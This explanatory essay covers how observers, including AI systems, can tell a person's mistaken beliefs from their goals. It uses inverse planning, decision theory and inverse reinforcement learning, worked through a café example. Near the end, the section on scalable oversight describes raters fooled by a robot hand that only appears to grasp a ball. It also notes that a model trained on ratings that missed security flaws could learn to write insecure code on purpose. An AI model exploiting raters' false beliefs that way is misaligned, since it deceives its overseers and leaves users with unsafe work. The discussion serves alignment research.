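# Telling a person's mistaken beliefs from their goals by what they do, see and say

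## How one action can fit a mistaken belief or a different goal

People explain one another's behaviour by what each person wants and believes. Inverse planning does this by calculation. A human or machine observer watches a person act and tries to work out which beliefs and goal would lead a roughly rational planner to do the same thing. Psychologists use inverse planning to model how people read each other. Computer scientists use its machine-learning version, inverse reinforcement learning, to estimate from behaviour a reward function, which is a numerical statement of what someone wants. Because an action comes from a belief and a goal together, quite different pairs of the two can predict the same behaviour, a problem in both fields called belief-desire confounding.

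Suppose Ana is out for a drink. The near café sells tea. The far café has either coffee or juice on any given day, and today it has juice. An observer who knows all this sees Ana walk past the near café towards the far one. She may want coffee and wrongly expect to find it there (the mistake hypothesis), or she may want juice and rightly expect to find it (the goal hypothesis).

### From belief and goal to action, and back

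Ana's belief is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible states of the world, here "the far café has coffee today" and "the far café has juice today". Her goal is a utility, a number for each outcome that measures how much she wants it. To value an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability she gives it, and add up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

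EU(a) = Σ b(s) · U(s, a)

The sum is over the states s, where b(s) is the probability Ana gives to s and U(s, a) is the utility of doing a if s is the true state. A perfectly rational agent who decides only once takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the rule in *One-Off Decisions*, from the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents.

Real people sometimes take the second-best action, and they do it more often when the two are close. The softmax choice rule allows for this by giving every action some probability, which rises with its expected utility:

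P(a) = exp(β · EU(a)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′))

Here the sum runs over all the actions a′ available to her. The softmax strength, β, sets how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes the rule as a widely used choice that can account for unsystematic departures from the best action. Systematic departures can mislead an observer who relies on this rule. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who treats every departure as random noise may well conclude that this person values smoking.

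So far the reasoning runs from mind to action. Bayes' rule runs it backwards. The observer starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis h about Ana's belief and goal, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the action would be if h were true:

P(h | a) ∝ P(a | h) · P(h)

Two hypotheses are easier to compare using odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the action doesn't change the odds.

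### Ana's walk in numbers

Let tea be worth 4 to Ana, the drink she wants 10 and the drink she does not want 0. Walking on costs her 1. She gives probability 0.9 to the drink she expects at the far café and 0.1 to the other one, and her softmax strength is 1. Stopping for tea is worth 4 on either hypothesis. On the mistake hypothesis, walking on is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

where coffee supplies the 10 and juice the 0. On the goal hypothesis juice supplies the 10 and coffee the 0, and nothing else in the line changes. Softmax then gives a probability of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴), or about 0.98, that she walks on. That holds for both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the observer thought the goal hypothesis three times as likely as the mistake hypothesis before Ana set out, three to one is still the right figure after she has passed the tea.

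The walk is still informative, because it would be very unlikely under the other two pairs of belief and goal, in which Ana expects the drink she does not want.

| Ana wants | Ana expects at the far café | Value of walking on | Probability that she walks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | coffee (mistaken) | 8 | 0.98 |
| juice | juice (correct) | 8 | 0.98 |
| coffee | juice (correct) | 0 | 0.02 |
| juice | coffee (mistaken) | 0 | 0.02 |

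An observer who began with all four pairs equally likely ends with a probability of about 0.49 on each of the first two and 0.01 on each of the others. The walk is therefore strong evidence that Ana expects to find what she wants, but the probability that she wants coffee rather than juice is still 0.5.

The observer's conclusion therefore depends entirely on the prior, which can strongly favour one hypothesis. Suppose coffee and juice are equally popular, and people who are 90% sure what a café has in stock are right nine times in ten. Then the observer should favour the goal hypothesis by nine to one, because a correct belief is nine times as common as a mistaken one. That may be a sensible bet, but it depends on a guess about how often people are mistaken, and that guess could be badly wrong if the café has just changed what it usually stocks.

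### Kind and strength

The two hypotheses about Ana differ over what she wants, which is a confound of kind. Even if the observer knows which drink she wants, there can be a confound of strength, because a stronger desire can offset a lower expectation of getting it. Suppose Ana wants coffee. If she thinks she will get it with probability 0.9 and its utility is 10, the product is 9. A probability of 0.6 and a utility of 15 also give 9. After subtracting 1 for the walk, she values the far café at 8 in both cases, so she walks on with probability 0.98. In the first case she has an ordinary taste for coffee and little doubt that she will get it, while in the second she has a craving and serious doubts. A probability of 0.3 and a utility of 30 would give the same result.

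*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) opens with an action that could come from a mistaken belief, a stronger desire or a different goal. Harold crosses campus on a Sunday to a library that turns out to be locked. The natural reading is that he wants a book and falsely believes the library is open. But he might be almost certain it is closed and need the book so badly that he goes on the off chance. Or he might know it is closed and be going to return a book in the night drop box. Context beyond the walk itself changes how likely each explanation is. The second becomes more likely if he arrives at midnight on a Saturday, and the third if he is carrying a book due back tomorrow.

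Ordinary observers explain the same path in both ways. Evans and colleagues showed 31 people the route of a man who ended up at one donut shop although another was closer to his starting point, and asked for written explanations. One person wrote that the man did not know there was a closer shop, and another that he might like the farther shop more. Both the false-belief and preference explanations scored higher than a third, that he had set out for a vegetarian café and given in to temptation on the way. Poor planning is therefore a third possible explanation of a walk like Ana's. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm that allows for poor planning and infers goals even from plans that fail.

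### Why a helper needs to know

Suppose the observer can call Ana back to the near café for tea, which is worth 4 to her. If she wants coffee, the walk will end in a drink she does not want, worth −1 once the effort of walking is included, so calling her back leaves her 5 better off. If she wants juice, the walk will end in something worth 9, so calling her back leaves her 5 worse off. The observer should therefore correct Ana if she has the mistaken belief, but let her go on if she has the other goal.

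John Stuart Mill drew the same line in *On Liberty*, in a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Paternalism*. If someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. Where harm is possible but not certain, Mill leaves an adult of sound mind to judge whether his motive is worth the risk. A man who steps onto a doubtful bridge may think it is sound, or he may need to reach the other side badly enough to accept the danger, so his action alone does not show which explanation is right.

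*Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) describes an experiment with small children in which an adult put a toy in one of two boxes. A second adult then moved the toy to the other box, either while the first was out of the room or while he watched. In both conditions, the first adult then tried and failed to open the original box, which was now empty. If he had missed the switch, he presumably wanted the toy, so the useful thing was to fetch it from the other box. If he had seen the switch, he must have wanted something else with the empty box, so the useful thing was to open it. Of the 18-month-olds, 72% went to the box with the toy when he had missed the switch, and 84% went to the empty box when he had seen it. Of the 16-month-olds, 80% made the right choice when he had missed the switch, but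 only 56% did when he had seen it, which is no better than chance.

In *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues again found that children between 18 and 32 months were more likely to help find the toy when the adult had missed the switch, but they challenge the claim that the children attribute a false belief to him. Whatever the children's reasons for helping, the dispute matters little for the confound, because the same tug at the same box calls for different help depending on whether the adult saw the switch.

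Software assistants face this problem with written requests. In an example from *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a programmer sees an error message about a missing module and asks an AI agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it as asked leaves the error in place. In a set of real coding conversations, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task, and agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes requests that merely leave something out, so it doesn't measure how often users were mistaken. Still, agents seem to fail partly because they never consider whether the user is mistaken. On the benchmark Ruan and colleagues built, models mostly gave better solutions when the prompt told them to infer the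 user's beliefs and use them in the answer, with an average gain of 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A helper that corrected every false belief it noticed would be a nuisance. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) steps in only when a person's mistake blocks what they are trying to do. In one scenario, David looks for an apple in the wrong place, and the robot fetches it from the refrigerator only after his search fails. This rule is reasonable, but it depends on the robot already knowing that David wants the apple.

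### From true beliefs to joint inference

Early models of inverse planning avoided the confound by assuming that the agent's beliefs were correct. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of a figure moving through simple mazes and asked which of several marked goals it was heading for. Their models applied Bayes' rule to a softmax planner, much as above, and tracked people's judgments closely. For instance, when the figure went around a wall and ignored a gap that led straight to goal B, both people and the model gave B a lower probability. Because the models assumed that the figure could see the whole maze, they had to infer only its goal.

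That simplification is fair for a maze seen from above, but it would be a serious error for Ana. An observer who assumes she knows what the far café has will reason that, if she wanted coffee, walking on would be worth −1 to her against 4 for tea, so she would almost never do it. If she wanted juice, walking on would be worth 9. The likelihood ratio is then about 148 to 1 in favour of juice. Neither the evidence nor her tastes have changed, so all of that confidence comes from assuming that she cannot be wrong about the café.

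To drop the assumption, the observer needs a model of a planner who can be wrong. The standard one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out for robots that cannot tell exactly where they are. A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, the reward for each action in each state, the things the agent might perceive, and the chance of perceiving each of them. The agent never has direct access to the state. It keeps a belief, a probability for every state, and chooses its actions on the strength of that belief. After each action a and observation o it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

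b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

T is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O is the chance of perceiving o on arriving there. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot starts on one of the other three without knowing which. Its moves go the wrong way one time in ten. After trying to move east once and not seeing the goal, it assigns a probability of 0.10 to being on the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. After a second such attempt, it assigns 0.74 to the fourth.

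Such a planner can update its beliefs without error and still hold a false one, because it has perceived too little or its memory has failed. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski simulate memory failure with an agent that must look at an object in one room and then go to the matching exit. An agent with perfect memory looks once and goes to the matching exit, while one with no memory learns to skip the room and guess. An observer who assumes the guessing agent's memory works could easily conclude that it doesn't care which exit is correct.

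In their 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues inverted a POMDP to infer belief and desire together, which they describe as the first attempt to explain people's joint inferences this way. In one scenario, a hungry student walks across a campus with two parking spots for three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). He can see the Korean truck in the first spot, but a building hides the second. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck and turns back. By the model's estimate, he probably hoped to find the Mexican truck, which is nowhere in the scene. Across such scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with the average ratings of 16 people at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a version that assumed true beliefs, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11. These figures measure agreement with human observers and cannot show whether the people or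 the model were right about the student, since an animated student has no beliefs to check against.

Baker's 2012 doctoral thesis, also titled *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, covers goal inference in one chapter and joint inference in the next, and Baker (2017) reports experiments that use the food trucks again. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) proposes a different formal account but still describes the Bayesian approach as well suited to attributing beliefs and desires jointly. The gap between 0.90 and 0.76 also fits an older finding that children attribute goals well before they attribute beliefs. Baker and colleagues' explanation is that reaching for a glass shows what a person wants more plainly than any movement shows what she thinks is in it.

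## What choices can reveal in principle

One walk is little evidence of what Ana believes. But even if the observer knew how she ranks every action she could take, including bets that nobody will ever offer her, the observer could not determine her beliefs without also assuming something about how she values outcomes. Philosophers and economists have studied this ideal case since the 1920s, because they hoped to define a person's beliefs by the bets she would accept.

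### One ranking, many beliefs

With p for her belief and u for her utility, Ana ranks actions by expected utility:

V(a) = Σ p(s) · u(s, a)

Now take another belief, q, with the same support, which means that it gives a probability above zero to exactly the same states. Pair it with a new utility:

v(s, a) = p(s) · u(s, a) / q(s)

When someone with belief q and utility v works out the value of an action, q cancels:

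Σ q(s) · v(s, a) = Σ p(s) · u(s, a) = V(a)

Each action has the same value under both pairs, so the actions rank the same way under both. Ana's occasional slips don't distinguish the pairs either, because softmax probabilities depend only on these values. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, derives the equivalence and concludes that the choices of someone who maximises expected utility are compatible with every belief that rules out no state.

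Under the mistake hypothesis, Ana thinks there is a 0.9 probability of coffee at the far café. The table compares her with someone who thinks coffee and juice are equally likely. The utilities of walking on include the effort.

| Belief (coffee, juice) | Action | Utility if coffee today | Utility if juice today | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | walk on | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | stop for tea | 4 | 4 | 4 |
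| 0.5, 0.5 | walk on | 16.2 | −0.2 | 8 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | stop for tea | 7.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

In the lower half of the table, a cup of tea at the near café is worth nine times as much on days when a different café has coffee. Most observers would reject that, assuming that an outcome is worth the same whichever state it occurs in. If tea must have the same value in both states, p(s)/q(s) must also be the same in both. Since the probabilities in each belief add up to 1, that ratio is 1, so q equals p.

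But the observer can also add a fixed amount to the utility of every action in a given state without changing the ranking. If the observer subtracts 3.2 from both actions on coffee days and adds 3.2 to both on juice days, the changes cancel at even odds, and the expected utilities are still 8 and 4. Tea is now worth 4 every day, and walking on is worth 13 or 3, so coffee itself is worth 14 and juice 4. These utilities describe an ordinary person who loves coffee, finds juice about as good as tea, and has no idea what the far café has today.

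The observer can rule her out only with a *difference* in value that stays the same across states, such as the gain from having a bun over not having one. The rescaling multiplies that gain by 1.8 on coffee days and by 0.2 on juice days. Adding a fixed amount can't make the gains equal again, because it cancels out of the difference.

### How Ramsey and Savage got probabilities out of preferences

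In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out to measure belief and desire together. The task seems circular, because inferring a person's beliefs from their bets requires knowing what the prizes are worth to them, and measuring that worth requires bets with known probabilities. Ramsey started with an ethically neutral proposition, such as a coin landing heads, whose truth makes no difference to the person in itself.

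Offer Ana a choice between coffee on heads with tea on tails, and tea on heads with coffee on tails. Suppose she is indifferent between the two bets, although she likes coffee better than tea. Let b be her belief in heads, and C and T the utilities of the drinks. As the algebra in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* has it, her indifference means that

b · C + (1 − b) · T = b · T + (1 − b) · C

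which rearranges to (2b − 1)(C − T) = 0. Since C and T differ, b must be one half, and nobody has had to put a number on either drink.

We can now use the coin to measure desire. Suppose Ana is indifferent between a bet that gives her coffee on heads and juice on tails, and one that gives her tea on heads and a bun on tails. Each prize has probability one half, so coffee and juice together are worth as much to her as tea and a bun together, and the gap between coffee and tea equals the gap between the bun and juice. If coffee is worth 10, tea 4 and juice 0, the bun is worth 6. With enough comparisons like this, we can build a full utility scale on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

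The observer can now use this scale to measure Ana's belief in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure prize worth 9 and a bet in which she gets a coffee on the spot if the far café has coffee today, and a juice if it doesn't. If b is the probability she gives to the café having coffee, then 9 = b × 10 + (1 − b) × 0, so b is 0.9.

Leonard Savage, a statistician, did not need a special proposition in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his system a person ranks acts, and an act is a list of what she gets in each possible state of the world. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she thinks the first more likely. This inference relies on two of Savage's axioms. P3 says that her ranking of prizes is the same whichever event brings them. P4 says that the event she would rather bet on stays the same whatever the prize. Savage derived numerical probabilities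 by comparing events with finely divided ones, such as long runs of coin tosses. He proved that anyone who obeys all his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with a single probability for each event and a single scale of utility, provided that a prize has the same utility in every state.

Using Savage's method, the observer can offer Ana a choice between two tickets. One is good for a bun if the far café has coffee today, and the other is good for a bun if it has juice. On the mistake hypothesis, the coffee ticket is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to her and the juice ticket 0.6, so she takes the coffee ticket with a probability of about 0.99. On the goal hypothesis, the figures swap. If she takes the coffee ticket, the odds shift by a factor of about 120 towards the mistake hypothesis, far more than her walk could shift them.

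### State-dependent utility

That inference assumes that Ana values a bun equally whether or not the far café has coffee. Suppose instead that a bun is worth 6 to her if the café has coffee and 12 if it doesn't, because the bun consoles her. If her belief that it has coffee is 0.9, she values the tickets at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. An observer who assumes the bun is equally good in both states would calculate her belief as 5.4/6.6, or about 0.82, instead of 0.9.

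Savage's axioms can't exclude (q, v) without also excluding (p, u), because they are conditions on a ranking and both pairs produce the same one. As Baccelli stresses, the single probability in Savage's theorem depends on ruling out state-dependent utility, and no choice can show that this assumption is right.

Baccelli gives an example, taken from Schervish and colleagues, in which prizes come in crowns or marks. If some event happens, the two currencies trade one for one, and if it doesn't, a mark is worth two crowns. Someone is willing to bet on the event at even odds in crowns. An observer who assumes that crowns hold their value for her will conclude that she gives the event a probability of 1/2, while one who converts the same bets to marks and assumes that marks hold their value will conclude 1/3. Her bets fit both conclusions, so the observers can't tell from them which currency holds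 its value for her.

Ramsey's coin is open to the same objection. Ana's indifference between the two bets also fits a belief of 1/3 in heads, if every prize is worth twice as much to her after heads as after tails. The algebra above excluded this by using the same C and T for both sides of the coin. Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem is already solved, and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a representation theorem that does not need neutral propositions. The assumption is hard to doubt for a coin, but it causes trouble in the last step, when the bet is on something Ana cares about, such as what the café has.

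Ramsey soon drew back from the psychological claim. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* reinterprets subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. On that reading, it may not matter which of many equivalent pairs of probabilities and utilities one uses, though it does matter to an observer who wants to know whether Ana has made a mistake.

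Experimenters have the same difficulty, since they usually pay people according to how some event turns out. Karni and Safra (1995) took the pessimistic view in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*. Karni (1999) was more hopeful in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, which presents an experimental design meant to recover the probabilities of people who maximise expected utility, even when their preferences depend on the state.

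Sometimes the dependence comes from a hidden stake, as when someone who bets on an election also owns shares that will rise or fall with the result. Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, give two kinds of procedure for this case. One infers the hidden holdings from earlier choices before it measures any belief. The other relies on utility having an upper and a lower limit. For example, a very large prize takes a person close to the upper limit whatever she already owns, so her holdings hardly matter. Both procedures make progress on hidden stakes, but the problem is harder when the person's utility for wealth itself changes with the state.

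Another way out goes back to the economist Jacques Drèze, who considered people able to influence the event they bet on. Suppose Ana can phone ahead and make coffee more likely, at no cost to herself, and does so only when she stands to gain. Her probabilities now vary with the action, say 0.9 and 0.1 for one action and 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Any rival account has to multiply her probabilities for coffee by one number, x, and those for juice by another, y, and the results must add up to 1 for both actions:

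0.9x + 0.1y = 1

0.5x + 0.5y = 1

The only solution is x = y = 1, which is her actual belief. The first equation alone has infinitely many solutions, including x = 5/9 and y = 5, which give the even odds in the table. In general, the observer needs as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof also assumes that the way utility depends on the state doesn't vary with the action. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) treats dependence on the action as a further dimension, which lets infinitely many more accounts fit the same preferences.

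Baccelli then shows that the same algebra applies to people who can't influence the state but don't maximise expected utility. A cautious person who holds several beliefs at once, and judges each action by the least favourable of them, also uses different probabilities for different actions. Her choices can sometimes reveal the whole set of beliefs. But the set may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as what she thinks likely, so separating it from her desires may not isolate her beliefs. The problem remains unsolved for an expected-utility maximiser who can't influence the state. The decision theorist Robert Nau concludes that probabilities have to come from what people say.

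### What Ana does once she knows the state

If the observer can't read Ana's belief from her choices, it may be possible to remove her uncertainty. Suppose she learns for certain that the far café has juice today. The sum over states shrinks to one term, u(juice, a), and her probabilities drop out. She should now turn back if the mistake hypothesis is true and keep going if the goal hypothesis is true. Whichever she does, the likelihood ratio of 148 to 1 is now justified, as it wasn't when the observer only assumed that she knew about the juice.

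This works because the two hypotheses imply different choices on a juice day. Rescaling from p to q can't create such a difference, because it multiplies every utility in a state by the same positive number, p(s)/q(s), so it doesn't change which action is better in that state. Revealing the state can therefore settle a confound of kind, as long as the rival goals imply different choices in the state revealed. A confound of strength remains because, in every state, the rival accounts imply the same choice.

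The coffee lover from earlier values coffee at 14 and juice at 4 and thinks the two equally likely. Like Ana on the mistake hypothesis, she prefers to turn back if told it is a juice day and to walk on if told it is a coffee day. But calling her back on a juice day leaves her only 1 better off, compared with 5 for Ana. If subtracting 2 for the interruption itself is appropriate, the helper should speak up for Ana but not for the coffee lover.

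A bun whose value doesn't depend on the state would let the observer tell Ana from the coffee lover, because the coffee lover would be indifferent between the two tickets. The observer could also count slips. With a softmax strength of 1, Ana turns back on a juice day with probability 0.99 and the coffee lover with probability 0.73, so the observer could tell them apart over many repetitions. But this replaces an assumption about outcomes with one about planning, namely that both are equally prone to slips and are no more careful once they know the state.

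Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* describes a case where choices reveal only the combined strength of a goal and a belief, and where confusing the two has harmful results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a pot of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who turns down low offers may dislike unfairness, by an amount F, or expect to gain an amount I later from a reputation for toughness, or both. For any share s below 0.4 of the pot, she accepts only if s is greater than F + I. A responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 therefore acts exactly like one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15, however many rounds one watches.

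If both players know that they will never meet again, only F counts, and even a proposer who has watched a thousand earlier games has to rely on a prior. If the proposer is 90% sure that reputation was the main reason, an offer of just over 0.05 has an expected return of about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, while a safe offer of just over 0.15 returns about 0.85. The proposer therefore makes the low offer. If the responder does dislike unfairness, she rejects it and neither player gets anything. Several offers in games that the responder knew to be one-off would have revealed F, because the smallest share she accepts measures it in money. That again assumes that money is worth the same to her in both settings.

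### If the planner is unknown too

So far we have assumed that Ana is a competent planner who usually takes the action she values most. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They represent a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. Their observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

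Without further assumptions, the person's behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Any reward function fits the behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs what the person does. This is a serious problem for a machine that acts on the person's behalf. Citing a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, it can't rule out a reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

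A preference for simple explanations does not rule out implausible hypotheses such as a planner that ignores its own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Two such hypotheses are very simple by this measure. One pairs a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. The other pairs a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. A program for either pair needs only a description of the policy and a few more lines. No rival can be much shorter, because any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy when the planner is run on the reward.

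Reversing the signs creates a different problem. On the most sensible account, Ana likes coffee and plans well. If she instead loathed coffee and reliably picked whatever was worst for her, she would behave identically, and the program describing her would be longer by little more than two minus signs. So we can't use simplicity even to distinguish what she wants from what she wants to avoid.

These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a human being is more complex than the silly ones. They argue that a sensible account would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger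 for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. This evidence is suggestive, but the reversed signs are enough to show that simplicity can't single out the sensible account. The observer also needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People presumably share some of these, since they often agree in how they interpret one another.

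Even once we settle on a planner, a milder problem remains, because several reward functions can lead to the same policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward function partially identifiable. If Ana never slipped, her walk would show only that 0.9 times the utility of coffee, less 1 for the effort, exceeds 4, so coffee could be worth 6 to her or 60. Her choices would reveal more if she were a softmax planner, because the frequency of her slips would depend on how far apart the options are in utility. Amin and Singh showed that watching an optimal agent in enough environments can remove most of this ambiguity, but more environments don't help when the planner is unknown. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under the standard models of the planner. They point out that it may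 do no harm if a machine only has to imitate someone, but that it matters a great deal if the machine has to infer her goals. They also expect every simple model of human planning to be wrong to some degree, so they study how much error the inference can tolerate.

### A rational planner with unknown beliefs

Ana's case lies between these two. Her planner is roughly rational, but the observer doesn't know her belief. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) infer people's rewards and their beliefs about a robot from ratings. They argue that the impossibility result doesn't apply here, because it depends on the freedom to choose the rule that turns rewards and beliefs into behaviour. Once the rule is fixed, each pair of reward and belief makes a definite prediction. Gong and Zhang concede that more than one reward can still fit the behaviour, and that having to learn the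 belief as well makes this ambiguity worse.

How much worse depends on which beliefs the observer considers. If a person may believe anything about what her actions do, any behaviour again fits any reward that depends on where she ends up and isn't the same everywhere. She might believe that whatever she actually does in each situation leads straight to the best place, and that every other action leads to the worst. A perfectly rational planner with that belief would behave exactly as she does. Here an absurd belief replaces the absurd planner. Gong and Zhang are right about the proof, but this argument reaches the same conclusion unless the observer limits what people might believe.

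Assuming rationality also helps because a rational person's beliefs respond to evidence. Ana's beliefs about the far café must fit what she has seen of it, and they will change when she reads the menu in the window. But nothing she could read would turn someone who picks the worst option into someone who picks the best. Suppose she learns that it is a juice day and turns back for tea. If she is rational, she prefers tea to a walk that ends in juice, but if she picks what she likes least, she prefers the walk. Even when Ana knows what the café is serving, an observer can infer which drink she wants only by assuming that she goes after what she wants.

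A preference for short descriptions is also not neutral, even once the planner is fixed. An observer who already has a description of the world can describe a true belief by referring to that description, but has to add to it to describe a false one. The preference would therefore favour the goal hypothesis, on which Ana is right about the café, before the observer had seen her move.

### When the observer knows the belief

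An observer who knows what a person believes can learn a good deal about her values from her judgements. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study this for people who rate the behaviour of an AI system. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes gave it a good rating because they thought it had grasped the ball, when the hand was only in front of it. An observer who knew what the raters believed could infer that they valued grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

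In Lang and Forré's model, each piece of behaviour has certain features to certain degrees, and the evaluator attaches a fixed value R(ω) to each feature ω. Her rating of what she observes, o, is

G(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

where ε(o, ω) is how strongly she *believes* the feature to be present. If the observer knows ε and the ratings, the values are the unknowns in a set of linear equations. In one example a child, Alice, rates four stories, and the features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral, 1 to a non-linear one with a moral, and 0 to a scary one with a moral. She gives 4 to a story that has three units of non-linearity and two of moral. The only solution is that she values rule-breaking at −2, non-linearity at 2, scariness at 1 and morals at −1.

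The method fails when a feature never enters the evaluator's beliefs. If she is judging computer code and misses the only security vulnerability in the samples, every ε for vulnerabilities is zero, and her ratings fit any value for them, including a positive one. An AI system trained on such an estimate could learn to write insecure code on purpose. Adding one sample in which she notices a vulnerability solves the problem, even though she still misses the first one. A false belief does no harm here if the observer knows about it and her beliefs vary enough. Lang and Forré prove that they vary enough if the true features of every possible behaviour are linear combinations of the features she believes she sees. Prior knowledge can fill some gaps. If children who like scary stories are known to dislike morals to the same degree, three of the four stories are enough to work out what Alice values.

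This model avoids the p–q equivalence by assuming that a feature has the same value wherever it appears and that the observer knows ε. If the observer doesn't know ε, the confound of strength returns, because a child who notices half as much of the scariness as another child but likes it twice as much will give each story the same rating as the other child.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, and they show that a looser model of those beliefs can be enough to infer the evaluator's values. The model must be able to reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows, and under it the ratings must still be consistent with only one way of valuing the behaviour. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain most of the concepts people use. Meeting the first requirement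 makes the second harder to meet, because the more beliefs a model allows for, the more ratings are needed to determine the values.

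## Estimating beliefs and goals together from one setting

Lang and Forré assume the observer already knows what the evaluator believes. Most observers don't, so researchers have also tried to estimate belief and goal together from behaviour in one setting, without intervening or asking questions. Collecting more of this behaviour helps less than one might hope.

Suppose a camera outside the near café films a hundred people with the same belief and tastes as Ana, each on a first visit to the street, and 98 of them walk on. With a softmax strength of 1, the expected utility of walking on must be about 4 higher than that of tea. Tea has a utility of 4 and the walk has a utility of −1, so the utility of the drink they want, multiplied by the probability they give to getting it, must be about 9. The film favours a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.9 over a utility of 10 and a probability of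 0.6 by about 16 billion to one. But it can't distinguish an ordinary taste (10 and 0.9) from a craving (30 and 0.3), or show whether the drink they want is coffee or juice.

The observer can choose among the remaining pairs only by using a prior. Suppose the observer finds probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 equally plausible, and gives the utility a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on 10. With a standard deviation of 5, a utility of 10 is about 3,000 times as plausible as one of 30. With a standard deviation of 20, it is only about 1.6 times as plausible. After watching the same film, an observer with the first prior would be almost certain that these people have an ordinary taste for the drink, while an observer with the second would be nearly undecided between that and a craving.

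### How assumptions fill the gap

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey inverse reinforcement learning together with its counterpart in economics, and count the unknowns. With |S| states and |A| actions, unlimited behaviour supplies |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, which are the probabilities of each action in each state. The rewards, the believed effects of actions and the rate at which the person discounts the future come to

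1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

On a grid of 49 squares with four possible moves, that is 147 numbers from which to work out 9,752.

Economists often close most of this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from records of what happens, leaving only the rewards unknown. If the far café serves juice nine days in ten and the observer assumes that the people in the film know it, their utilities for coffee and juice must satisfy 0.1 · C + 0.9 · J = 9. A utility of 0 for coffee and 10 for juice satisfies this equation. If they really wanted coffee and wrongly expected it, the observer has their tastes backwards and can't detect the error from the film.

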